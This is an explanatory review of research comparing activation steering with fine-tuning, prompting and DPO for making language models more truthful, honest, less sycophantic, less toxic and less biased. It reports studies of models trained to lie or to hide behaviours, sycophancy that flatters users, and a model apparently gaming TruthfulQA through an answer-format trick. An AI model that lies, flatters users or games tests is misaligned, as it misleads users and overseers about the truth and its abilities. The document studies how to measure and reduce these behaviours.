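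Nguyen and colleagues presented the work at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025. In the abstract, they report an average gain of 3 points on the question-answering benchmarks, which matches the lead over LITO. The average lead over DPO on Llama-3.1-8B was 3.4 points. They give the loss from removing the preservation penalty as 3.86 points, but that is the loss for sparsity, and the ablation scores imply 4.57 points for the preservation penalty.

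Ogasawara and colleagues tried to compare their method with MAT-Steer, but couldn't fully reproduce its data split or adapt its code. Their unsteered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 63.0 on TruthfulQA, 89.0 on ToxiGen and 59.5 on BBQ. The chat model in the MAT-Steer study, presumably the same one, scored 51.20, 49.97 and 53.13 before steering. The ToxiGen scores differ by 39 points, about five times the 7.9 points that MAT-Steer gained on that model. Differences in prompts, scoring and test items could explain the discrepancies.

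## Truthfulness and honesty in other comparisons

MAT-Steer's lead over SFT on TruthfulQA has a precedent in ITI, which Li and colleagues compared with SFT and few-shot prompting in 2023. Alex Turner, who worked on CAA, later cited that comparison as evidence that steering beats fine-tuning. The ITI results only partly support this claim. When Turner's team at Google DeepMind tested steering on much stronger models, the advantage disappeared.

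### ITI against SFT and few-shot prompting

Li and colleagues gave each method 5% of TruthfulQA's questions, about 41, because few-shot prompting could fit only a limited number of examples in the prompt. The model was LLaMA-7B, without any instruction training. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models scored its free-form answers, one for truthfulness and the other for informativeness. The table gives the scores in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last column is the informativeness score, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score.

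| Method | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Multiple choice | Informative (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 97 |
| SFT | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 77 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | 100 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 89 |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 | 96 |

SFT made the model almost as truthful as ITI did, but scored 7.4 points lower on the combined score, mainly because nearly a quarter of the model's answers were uninformative. Few-shot prompting matched ITI on truthfulness without making the model evasive, so it beat ITI by 6 points on the combined score. Using ITI together with few-shot prompting added another 1.9 points. On the multiple-choice questions, ITI had almost no effect.

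The SFT baseline may also have been trained too lightly. On ordinary web text, SFT barely changed the model's next-token probabilities (a divergence of 0.01, where 0 means no change), while ITI changed them far more (0.40). SFT had an advantage in this comparison because its training alternated between TruthfulQA and text from the same web collection. Even so, Li and colleagues could probably have trained harder on TruthfulQA without changing these probabilities as much as ITI did.

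ITI's best-known result is on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, where it raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%. On Vicuna, another such version, it raised the score from 51.5% to 74.0%. For both tests, Li and colleagues found the steering directions on one half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. They didn't fine-tune or prompt Alpaca and Vicuna with the same questions, so the experiment shows that ITI can greatly improve the scores of models that already have general instruction training, but it doesn't show whether ITI beats training on truthful answers.

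In a control experiment on LLaMA-7B, steering along random directions gave a combined score of 31.2%, less than a point above the unchanged model. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance to the model would have produced the gains.

The directions also carried over somewhat to other questions. Li and colleagues took real Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset and had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer to each. LLaMA-7B gave the true answer the higher probability on 46.6% of them, and ITI raised this to 51.3%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ITI raised the score from 89.6% to 91.1%. Li and colleagues reported no SFT or prompting results for these tests, so the tests don't show which method transfers best.

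### The dispute over sycophancy

The next comparison concerned sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. When Panickssery and colleagues released CAA, Turner claimed that it outperformed SFT and few-shot prompting at making replies more or less sycophantic, and that the benefits of steering and SFT are additive.

To test this, the CAA team used the same two-option questions to build a sycophancy vector and to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-chat. Fine-tuning changed only layer 15, where they also added the vector. They trained one copy of the model to choose the letter of the sycophantic answer and another to choose the other letter. Both chose the intended letter on more than 95% of new questions. The models then answered open-ended questions, such as whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress, and Claude 2 judged which replies were sycophantic.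 The table gives the percentages.

| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| None | 1 | 8 | 22 |
| Against sycophancy | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The results for increasing sycophancy support both of Turner's claims. The vector raised the sycophancy rate by 14 percentage points and fine-tuning raised it by 4.5. Combining them produced a rate of 32.5%, compared with the 26.5% expected if the two effects had added up.

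Developers usually want less sycophancy, however, and the results for reducing it are not very informative. Fine-tuning lowered the rate from 8% to 2%, subtracting the vector lowered it to 1%, and using both lowered it to 2%.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had questioned whether steering could reduce sycophancy more than fine-tuning could. He guessed that Meta had never trained its chat models against obvious sycophancy, and that such training would eliminate it. Another participant argued that the 2% result proved Greenblatt right. Turner replied that he had predicted only that the benefits of the two methods would add up, and that the test could not show this because each method alone brought the rate close to zero. He offered to repeat the test with harder questions.

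Turner is right that the test couldn't detect an added benefit. For the same reason, the one-percentage-point difference between steering and SFT can't support the claim that steering reduces sycophancy more.

Greenblatt also objected that the team had trained the fine-tuned models to pick answer letters but tested them on free text. He asked why they hadn't trained on the behaviour they wanted, such as written replies that disagree with users who are wrong. He accepted that steering sometimes needs fewer examples than ordinary LoRA training. But he would be "pretty surprised" if steering could add anything after training on plenty of good example replies, followed by reinforcement learning towards the same goal.

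The team expected an added benefit because SFT on letters soon leaves the model with little more to learn, a limit that CAA's averaging avoids. This plausibly explains why the vector transferred better from letters to free text. We can infer little from it about developers who can train on written replies, which contain far more to learn from than one letter. Others in the discussion suggested giving more weight to answers to which the model assigned low probability, or using DPO on the contrast pairs. Either would have been a stronger baseline than SFT on letters.

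The comparison with few-shot prompting was even weaker. On the 13B model, sycophantic example prompts increased sycophancy more than the vector did. Examples meant to reduce sycophancy seemed to increase it slightly, which suggests that they were poor prompts. One of the CAA researchers agreed that this criticism was fair and that nobody had optimised the prompts. Every condition also included a system prompt asking for honesty, which may have hidden part of the effect of prompting.

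*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) compares activation steering with a method based on fine-tuning. The method trains two LoRA additions, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and adds the difference between them to the model's weights. The monthly review *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* reports results on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA questions with misleading hints. The method raised the share of correct answers from 66% to 76% without lowering ordinary accuracy, while activation steering with an effect of similar size reduced accuracy. A version of the method that changed only bias terms also beat activation steering. Since activation steering is also a bias change, much of the advantage may come from training the change instead of averaging activations.

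### Steering Gemini 1.5 on TruthfulQA

Turner's team at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether steering would beat standard methods on a commercial model. CAA had worked on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested that it didn't work on Gemini 1.5, so the team trained vectors with BiPO. On Llama-2-7B-chat, BiPO had raised the MC1 score by about 15 points and CAA by only about 3.

The study split TruthfulQA into 256 questions for training, 256 for validation and 304 for testing. The LoRA baseline had a rank of only 1 but changed every layer. The BiPO vector was tuned thoroughly, including its length, sign and learning rate. The few-shot prompt contained all 256 training questions. The table shows multiple-choice results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of the two models tested. The second version of Flash was a moderate upgrade that Google released during the project.

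| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| BiPO vector | gain of 16 points | 92.6% |
| LoRA | gain of 17.8 points | at least 95% |
| BiPO vector and LoRA | 93.3% (gain of about 19 points) | no gain over LoRA |

On the first version, steering looked very good compared with prompting and was slightly behind LoRA. Adding steering to LoRA seemed to help a little, but the team estimated the gain at 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.7, so it could easily have been due to chance.

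On the second version of Flash, the vector worked at least as well as before, with a gain of 17.6 points, but the gain from prompting rose from 4 points to 20. The first version had gained little from examples in its prompt, which left a lot for the trained methods to add. The second version could use the examples directly, so the vector no longer had an advantage over prompting.

Turner's team later concluded that the first version of the model had been poor at learning from examples in its prompt, and that noticing this earlier could have saved them a lot of time. Their experience fits the AxBench results, in which prompting matched the best trained method on a 2B model and did much better than it on a 9B model. A steering vector can beat prompting simply because the model makes poor use of its prompt, and that advantage may disappear with the next release.

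The 2.4-point gap between the vector and the 256-example prompt is uncertain because each score, measured on 256 questions, has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The results are good evidence that steering had no advantage on the second version, but weak evidence that it was worse. They also don't rule out that adding steering to LoRA helps, because a model that already scores 95% has only about 13 wrong answers left to correct.

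Other signs of success also disappeared with the second version of Flash. The team first tested free-form answers by having Gemini 1.5 Pro compare replies from the steered and unsteered models. On the first version, the steered model won 56.6% of the time, a statistically significant result. On the second, steering made the answers slightly worse, which the team confirmed by rating pairs of replies without knowing which were steered. An internal user who had strongly preferred steering to a system prompt now strongly preferred the system prompt. Gains from a single training example disappeared too.

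The vector raised multiple-choice scores but didn't improve free-form answers, which suggests that the model learned something about the test rather than becoming more truthful. The multiple-choice prompts listed all the options together, so the model could have learned the odd-one-out trick that Turner later described in *Gaming TruthfulQA*. It could have learned the same trick through LoRA or the long prompt, so the 95% scores with those methods aren't good evidence of truthfulness either.

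The team concluded that the vectors had at best left performance unchanged on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a made-up answer. A vector trained on TruthfulQA had initially seemed to improve factual accuracy more generally, raising the score on one part of HaluEval from 25% to 56%, but the team then found that their copy of the data had the correct answer reversed for every question. If each question had two possible answers, the true score had fallen from 75% to 44%.

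Putting 32 examples in the prompt transferred somewhat better than steering vectors chosen to preserve the model's other abilities. Placing TruthfulQA examples before questions from other datasets raised the accuracy of the second version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on Natural Questions and on the hallucination questions from the CAA work, but lowered it on HaluEval.

The team ended the project but remained interested in gated steering. They found that ordinary DPO worked about as well as BiPO for training vectors, and recommended DPO because it is simpler.

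### From accuracy to honesty

TruthfulQA measures whether answers are correct. Honesty is whether a model says what it believes, so a model can be honest but mistaken, or give a correct answer that it believes is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. Larger models gave more accurate answers on it but were no more honest.

The distinction between truthfulness and honesty matters for steering because the original argument for ITI was about honesty. Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percentage points between how accurately a probe could separate true answers from false ones and how often LLaMA-7B gave true answers. They took this as a sign that the model had information its answers didn't reflect. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because a probe choosing between two labels would be right about half the time by guessing, and it may also pick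 up on the wording of true answers. Testing honesty directly requires cases where a model gives a false answer and there is independent evidence that it has the correct information.

### Anthropic's tests on dishonest models

In November 2025, a study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* compared ways of making dishonest models tell the truth. Anthropic used 32 models that showed different forms of dishonesty. Some had been trained to lie about a particular fact.

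The best single method was SFT on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception, with no examples from the test settings. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, this training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Steering vectors did worse than these simple methods.

SFT seems to have worked because the model would otherwise have lied in response to the training prompts. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a related study that trained models to admit their mistakes, training had almost no effect on later honesty when the data contained only honest admissions that the model would have made anyway. Showing a model more correct answers to easy questions is therefore unlikely to help.

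*Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* reports that steering reduced dishonesty by about 15% in Anthropic's tests. If that figure applies to the overall average, steering raised honesty from 27% to about 38%. On the same scale, SFT reduced dishonesty by 34%, and SFT with prompts reduced it by 52%.

The same paper argues that better vectors would have improved honesty much more. Its vector is built from 50 scenarios, each with replies that the model wrote under an honest and a malicious system prompt. The direction comes from a classifier trained on the two sets of activations, and a search over every layer determined where to apply it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the fixed vector raised the MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 77.1%. A gated version raised it to 81.2%, cutting dishonesty by about 60% from the baseline. The fixed vector produced most of the improvement, so gating doesn't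 explain why these results are so much better than Anthropic's.

The two percentages come from different models and different kinds of lie, so the gap between 60% and 15% can't all be due to better vectors. Stronger evidence that the choice of vector matters comes from AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours that an automated investigator tries to uncover. With the new vector, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 83% to 91% of the time. With the honesty vector that AuditBench provided, it succeeded on 35% to 39% of the same targets, less often than with no steering. A weak result for one honesty vector is therefore little evidence of how well another would work.

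These experiments show that steering can increase honesty a lot, but they had no fine-tuned baseline, so they don't show that it does so better than SFT. The strongest settings also made replies to ordinary instructions worse. Replies from the fixed vector and from the gated version that scored 81.2% each beat the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time. A different gated version won 42% of the time and scored 75.5% on MASK, so its score is the more useful figure.

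Anthropic's comparison may also have given steering much less data. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an honesty vector that Anthropic had found effective. The vector came from a single contrast pair, in which a model instructed to deceive either admitted or denied it. If the weak result came from this vector, the test in effect compared steering from one contrast pair with training on a whole dataset.

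A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might now believe the sky is green, or have learned the reply as a reflex. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveys seven families of models trained to lie and, for most, reports only limited evidence that the models believe the opposite of what they say. If some of Anthropic's models had come to believe their false statements, no method could have made them admit to lying, which would lower the scores for both SFT and steering.

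### Censored Qwen3 models

Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that their developers had trained to censor certain topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that the facts are stored in the models.

The study used 90 test questions on 12 topics, along with more than 1,500 facts drawn from GPT-4.1-mini's answers and checked by Gemini 3 Flash. Each method produced ten replies per question from two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Gemini 3 Flash scored each reply for honesty and recorded which facts the reply mentioned or contradicted. The study used ten separate questions to choose the best settings for each method.

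None of the methods used examples about the censored topics:

- For steering, Casademunt and colleagues used Anthropic's single-pair vector and a mean-difference vector from 306 contrast pairs. In each of these pairs, the reply was the same, but the instruction asked for either accurate or false information.
- For few-shot prompting, they put 16 TruthfulQA questions in the prompt with correct answers that the model itself had written. They also tried system prompts, such as one telling the model never to lie or withhold facts.
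- For fine-tuning, they used honest replies to prompts that encourage deception, and honest confessions after a deceptive reply.

Nearly all the methods tested improved on the unchanged models. Few-shot prompting and honesty fine-tuning were among the most reliable, but steering was not. The strongest result came from the 8B model, which revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after, with the ten replies to each question pooled. The table compares these results with Anthropic's.

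| Method | Anthropic's dishonest models | Censored Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% honest | 26% of facts (8B model) |
| Steering | About 38% honest, if the 15% cut applies to the average | Not among the most reliable methods |
| Few-shot prompting | – | Among the most reliable methods |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52% honest | Among the most reliable methods; 73% of facts (8B model) |
| Honesty fine-tuning and prompts | 65% honest | – |

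Poor vectors are a less convincing explanation for steering's result here. The single pair and the 306 pairs performed about equally well, so more data of this kind didn't help, though neither set used replies that the model had written under honest and malicious prompts. A bad choice of layer is also less likely to be the cause. Casademunt and colleagues tried layers at half and three quarters of the model's depth, and *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* found the best layer at about half depth in a related model, Qwen3.6-27B.

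The successful methods may have worked partly by weakening the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Filling the prompt with replies to random chat questions unrelated to truthfulness also increased honesty. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship training may have less effect later in a conversation. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instruction data also made the models more truthful, but using DeepSeek's answers to the same questions made them less truthful. Honesty data still worked better than ordinary chat data, so the content of the examples seems to matter.

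*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* gives another reason for caution. Its training examples had true or false final answers to unrelated questions, such as whether an author was male or female. Training on true answers and training on false ones changed the models' replies to the 90 censorship questions by the same amount. This doesn't overturn the result of Casademunt and colleagues, because their honesty data was different. But it does mean that a fine-tuned model can reveal more facts without learning anything about honesty. Only a control with false answers would show how much of the gain is unrelated to honesty.

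The ranking also depends on the choice of questions. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew a mix of false and truthful replies over questions that the models always refused. On refused questions, they would expect abliteration to win easily. This method finds the direction in the activations associated with refusal and removes it from the weights. It is closely related to steering, so a test made up of refused questions could have favoured editing a direction over training on examples.

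Casademunt and colleagues tried only prompting on larger models, leaving out steering and fine-tuning because the models were too large to run on their own hardware. DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all had honesty scores below 30% to begin with. Adding 16 TruthfulQA examples to the prompt greatly increased the number of facts in their replies and reduced both lies and refusals.

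## Toxicity and bias in other comparisons

MAT-Steer outperformed DPO on ToxiGen and BBQ in multiple-choice tests, which are weak evidence about what models write. Most other studies of toxicity use RealToxicityPrompts and score the model's own continuations. Researchers have also studied the internals of models to find out what DPO changes when it makes their writing less toxic.

### What DPO changes inside the model

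Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. They concentrated on the multilayer perceptron in each layer, whose output is a sum over 4,096 neurons:

Σ mᵢvᵢ

Neuron i always writes the same vector vᵢ to the residual stream. The input affects only mᵢ, which is how strongly the neuron fires.

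To find the neurons involved in toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or harmless. They then picked the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest in direction to the probe's weights. Many of these vectors make swear words and insults more likely.

The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was its output when a toxicity classifier was used to shift its activations towards toxic text. After training, the model continued "You are such a piece of" with "work. I have been a fan of your work".

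DPO hardly changed the weights. All of them, including the vectors of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. But those neurons fired less, because small changes across the layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that trigger them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's toxic abilities without removing them. They could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating the neurons.

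In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the original explanation that DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of toxic neurons. They ran the pre-DPO model with its 256 most toxic neurons set to their average activations after DPO. This achieved only 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The original explanation therefore accounts for only a small part of the reduction, especially in newer models.

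Most of the reduction came from slight changes in activation across all the neurons. After DPO, output along the toxicity direction fell for 52% to 58% of them and rose for the rest, so the changes largely cancelled out and left a modest net reduction. Among the neurons that contributed to the reduction, those whose vectors point towards toxicity became less active, and those whose vectors point away from it became more active.

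Yang and colleagues then copied the post-DPO average activations of only the helpful neurons into the original models. Toxicity fell more than it did with DPO in two models, and 85% to 94% as much in the other two. This test was likely to produce a large effect because it left out every neuron that DPO had shifted toward toxicity.

*D-STEER* claims that DPO shifts activations mostly along one direction. These findings are compatible with that claim, because many small changes in neurons can add up to one shared shift in the residual stream. But Yang and colleagues measured every neuron against a single toxicity direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, roughly for obscenities, milder insults and sexual language, about 75% of the neurons pointed towards toxicity on at least one and away from it on another. The division into helpful and unhelpful neurons therefore depends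 on measuring toxicity along a single direction.

### Subtracting a toxicity direction

If DPO produces a net shift away from toxicity, subtracting a toxicity direction might have the same effect without any training. Both teams tried this by subtracting the probe's weights, multiplied by a chosen strength, from the last layer's activations. They tested it on the 1,199 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts most likely to draw a toxic continuation.

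In GPT-2 medium, subtraction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 and DPO lowered it to 0.208, so subtraction achieved 85% of DPO's reduction. Lee and colleagues chose the strength of the subtraction so that both methods gave about the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (23.6 with subtraction and 23.3 with DPO, up from 21.7).

DPO had a clearer advantage in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for that model and Gemma-2-2B, with perplexity given as a logarithm. F1 measures how closely the words in a model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences match those in the real continuations, so higher is better.

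| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity | Log perplexity | F1 | Gemma-2-2B: toxicity | Log perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.496 | 1.94 | 0.225 | 0.488 | 4.61 | 0.231 |
| Direction subtracted | 0.335 | 2.72 | 0.187 | 0.260 | 5.52 | 0.228 |
| Direction subtracted at higher strength | 0.267 | 3.53 | 0.180 | 0.251 | 5.64 | 0.226 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 2.69 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 5.15 | 0.228 |
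| 1% change to 55% of neurons | 0.241 | 1.96 | 0.196 | 0.216 | 4.56 | 0.210 |

DPO produced less toxic text than subtraction in all four models, even when Yang and colleagues increased the subtraction strength until perplexity was clearly worse than DPO's. However, their subtraction method was a weak form of steering. The direction came from a classifier's weights, and directions of this kind did worse than mean differences in both ITI and AxBench. Subtracting it at the last layer also has much the same effect on every prompt. A mean-difference vector in a middle layer would have been a better test.

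The last row of the table shows an edit that Yang and colleagues designed to imitate DPO. It selects the 55% of neurons whose vectors line up most closely with the toxicity direction or its opposite, and raises or lowers each one's activation by 1%, whichever should reduce toxicity. The edit tied with DPO on Llama and did better on the other three models.

Yang and colleagues describe the edit as outperforming DPO while preserving perplexity. They are right about perplexity, since DPO roughly doubled Llama's and the edit barely changed it. But the edit had a lower F1 score than DPO in all four models, so which method better preserved quality depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues also seem to have chosen the 55% figure using scores on the test prompts, while DPO was trained on Wikipedia sentences and had to generalise to those prompts.

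Another version of the edit needs no labelled comments because it replaces the probe with the difference between the average embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for its input tokens) of five swear words and five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace". With 60% of the neurons edited, Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.258, close to DPO's 0.241. Since a direction based on a few swear words did nearly as well as DPO, the test may largely measure swearing.

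Toxicity directions can also be used to change a model's weights permanently. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) introduces ProFS, which finds several toxic directions in the activations and removes them from the weights of the multilayer perceptrons. The paper argues that this resembles a single step of DPO with the noise removed. ProFS works well even with mislabelled examples, but choosing the directions poorly can badly damage the model's other abilities.

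### Low toxicity with unreadable text

In April 2026, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, presented a more elaborate form of steering called A-LQR. At every layer, it adds this vector to the latest token's activation z:

(β* − v · z) K v

Here v is a mean-difference vector of length 1 that points from toxic to harmless text, and β* is the target position along it. The edit is large when the activation is far from the target and zero when the activation is at the target. If the matrix K left v unchanged, the edit would be the same as in the method of Ogasawara and colleagues, which moves each activation to a chosen position along the vector.

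K adjusts the edit to account for how later layers will change it. Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer as a linear function and use the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from control engineering, to balance hitting the targets against keeping the edits small. They compute K once and reuse it for every prompt, which works only if a layer responds similarly to different inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, this similarity reached about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 in early and late layers, but was lower in the middle layers.

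They tested the method on 1,000 random openings from RealToxicityPrompts, five times. They used a classifier to identify toxic continuations and Mistral-7B to measure the continuations' perplexity, which is high when the steered model writes strange text. The table compares A-LQR with ITI, with the earlier steering method Mean-AcT, and with S-PID, a simpler controller that Skifstad and colleagues built to aim at the same targets.

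| Method | Llama-3.2-1B: toxic (%) | Perplexity | Qwen-2.5-3B: toxic (%) | Perplexity | Llama-3-8B: toxic (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.40 | 8.9 | 3.40 | 9.0 | 5.14 | 6.7 |
| ITI | 0.56 | 11.7 | 0.54 | 10.3 | 0.64 | 9.4 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.18 | 31.9 | 0.04 | 23.0 | 0.72 | 7.9 |
| S-PID | 0.04 | 192.0 | 0.66 | 375.9 | 0.66 | 8.1 |
| A-LQR | 0.04 | 11.9 | 0.12 | 22.4 | 0.12 | 8.4 |

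S-PID and A-LQR tie for the lowest toxicity on Llama-3.2-1B. But S-PID's perplexity of 192 suggests that it had stopped the model from writing sensible English, and incoherent text is seldom toxic.

Other common checks did not reveal the problem. With S-PID, Qwen-2.5-3B had a perplexity of 376, but its MMLU score was 66.9%, slightly above the original 66.5%. The share of distinct word pairs in its output rose from 0.67 to 0.84. Skifstad and colleagues treat a higher share as better because damaged models often repeat themselves, but random text also has many distinct word pairs.

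On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR reduced toxic continuations from 257 to about 6 in 5,000 with a small rise in perplexity, but perplexity more than doubled on Qwen-2.5-3B. On Llama-3.1-70B, A-LQR reduced the toxic share from 5.64% to 1.12% with almost no change in perplexity.

Skifstad and colleagues compared A-LQR only with other steering methods. Its scores can't be compared with the DPO scores above, because the prompts were easier, the toxicity classifier was different and perplexity measured something else. It is still unknown whether the best current steering method reduces toxicity more than DPO at the same quality of writing.

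### Painless Activation Steering

*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) reports the broadest test of steering on social bias outside MAT-Steer. It tests three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 18 tasks. Ten are categories of BBQ, such as disability, nationality and religion. The rest cover moral judgement, TruthfulQA, sycophancy, and knowledge and reasoning.

Their method builds a steering vector from a model's own mistakes. They run the model on the training questions and keep the ones it gets wrong. For each one, they form a contrast pair from the question with the correct answer and the question with the model's answer. The steering vector is the mean difference between the two sides of these pairs, and they use a validation set to choose the layer and strength.

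This version raised accuracy on the BBQ tasks by an average of 10.1 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, went from about 72% to 83%. Using the same question on both sides of each pair seems to matter. On a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, matched pairs raised accuracy by 10.4 points, while a version that compared questions the model had answered correctly with different questions it had got wrong raised it by only 1.8. This supports the suspicion that unmatched examples made the mean difference perform worse in AxBench.

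In two of the models, steering had little effect on the three knowledge and reasoning tests. The DeepSeek model improved by about 4 points on them, so part of its gain on BBQ may come from getting better at multiple-choice questions in general. Cui and Chen also removed the answer options from the BBQ tasks and had GPT-4o grade written answers. Steering still helped on all ten tasks, although accuracy was lower.

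Steering alone did not consistently outperform few-shot prompting in Cui and Chen's experiments, where the prompt included ten questions that the model had got wrong. Adding steering to this prompt raised BBQ accuracy by a further 3.2 points, compared with a gain of 10.1 points from steering without the examples. Ten examples in a prompt therefore seem to provide much of the benefit of steering, even though up to 2,400 training questions were available for building the steering vectors.

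Cui and Chen also report that steering adds to SFT, but they tested this on TruthfulQA, not on bias. With Vicuna-7B, steering improved accuracy by 22% and SFT improved it by 9%. Steering the fine-tuned model improved accuracy by 27%, which they could not distinguish statistically from steering alone. They took the fine-tuned model from Hugging Face, so the SFT baseline had not been tuned for this comparison. The result is good evidence that steering can improve an existing fine-tuned model, but weak evidence that steering beats SFT.

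The largest reported gain, 34.8% on "alignment", is doubtful. It averages results from TruthfulQA and a sycophancy test on which Llama's accuracy supposedly started at 63% and rose by 43 points, to 106%. The figures for the other two models also add up to more than 100%, so either the starting scores or the gains must be wrong. The sycophancy test is also weak, because a vector that made the model contradict every user could get full marks. In the example Cui and Chen give, a liberal politician asks how much more needs to be done for equal rights, and the correct answer is "Nothing at all".

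### Looking fairer by refusing to answer

BBQ includes both ambiguous and unambiguous stories. A model that becomes more reluctant to answer will do better on the ambiguous ones and worse on the unambiguous ones, and the two effects may not cancel out.

Suppose a test has 50 stories of each type, and steering makes a model more cautious without changing its prejudices:

| Result | Before steering | After steering |
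|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: "cannot tell" (correct) | 25 | 45 |
| Ambiguous: the stereotyped person | 20 | 4 |
| Ambiguous: the other person | 5 | 1 |
| Unambiguous: correct person | 45 | 36 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 81% |

Overall accuracy rises by 11 points, about as much as Llama's did in Cui and Chen's experiments. But the model fails 14 of the 50 unambiguous stories, up from 5, and when it names someone in an ambiguous story, it still follows the stereotype four times out of five.

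BBQ's own bias score has the same weakness. For ambiguous stories, the score is the share of named people who fit the stereotype, rescaled so that 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the stereotype, then multiplied by the error rate. It falls by 80%, from 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 before steering to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 afterwards, even though the preference of 0.6 has not changed.

Cui and Chen's method could produce this effect. If a model's mistakes are mostly ambiguous stories in which it names someone, then most of the correct answers in the contrast pairs will be some form of "not answerable", and the steering vector will point towards that reply. If the model is already too cautious, the vector could push it towards naming someone. Their average gain of 10.1 points combines the two types of story, so it doesn't show whether steering made a model less prejudiced or only more cautious.

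In an early test of steering against social bias, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic adjusted 29 sparse-autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet and measured the effect on BBQ. Moderate steering could change the bias scores without much loss of general ability, but strong steering damaged the model. Some features also changed forms of bias not covered by their labels. A feature related to neutrality lowered bias scores in most categories, possibly because it made the model more willing to say that it couldn't tell. The study did not compare steering with fine-tuning.

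### Reasoning swayed by believable conclusions

Models also tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, a bias unrelated to social groups. For example, a model may accept an invalid argument with a true conclusion, such as "All flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers." It may also reject a valid argument with a false conclusion, such as "All things with fins live in the desert and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert."

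In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) compared steering with SFT as ways to correct this. They paired 2,780 English arguments with abstract versions, such as "All X need Y". For each steered layer, they trained a small neural network to predict an abstract argument's activation from that of an ordinary argument with the same validity. At inference time, they blended the prediction into the language model's activations.

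Their main score multiplies overall accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between problems where logic and plausibility agree and problems where they conflict. A model with 95% accuracy on the first kind and 65% on the second has an overall accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.30, so it scores 56%. The table gives this score for three models. The training data were all in English, so results in the other languages show how well each method transfers. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step.

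| Model and language | No change | Steering | SFT | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 50.8 | 94.99 | 98.57 | 81.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, six high-resource languages | 42.9 | 85.43 | 84.63 | 57.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, three low-resource languages | 55.2 | 65.30 | 70.12 | 55.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, English | 51.8 | 98.25 | 98.78 | 69.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B, six high-resource languages | 43.9 | 89.65 | 93.39 | 58.54 |
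| Gemma-2-9B, three low-resource languages | 47.0 | 76.62 | 76.96 | 53.58 |
| Mistral-7B, English | 30.2 | 94.77 | 88.09 | 34.25 |
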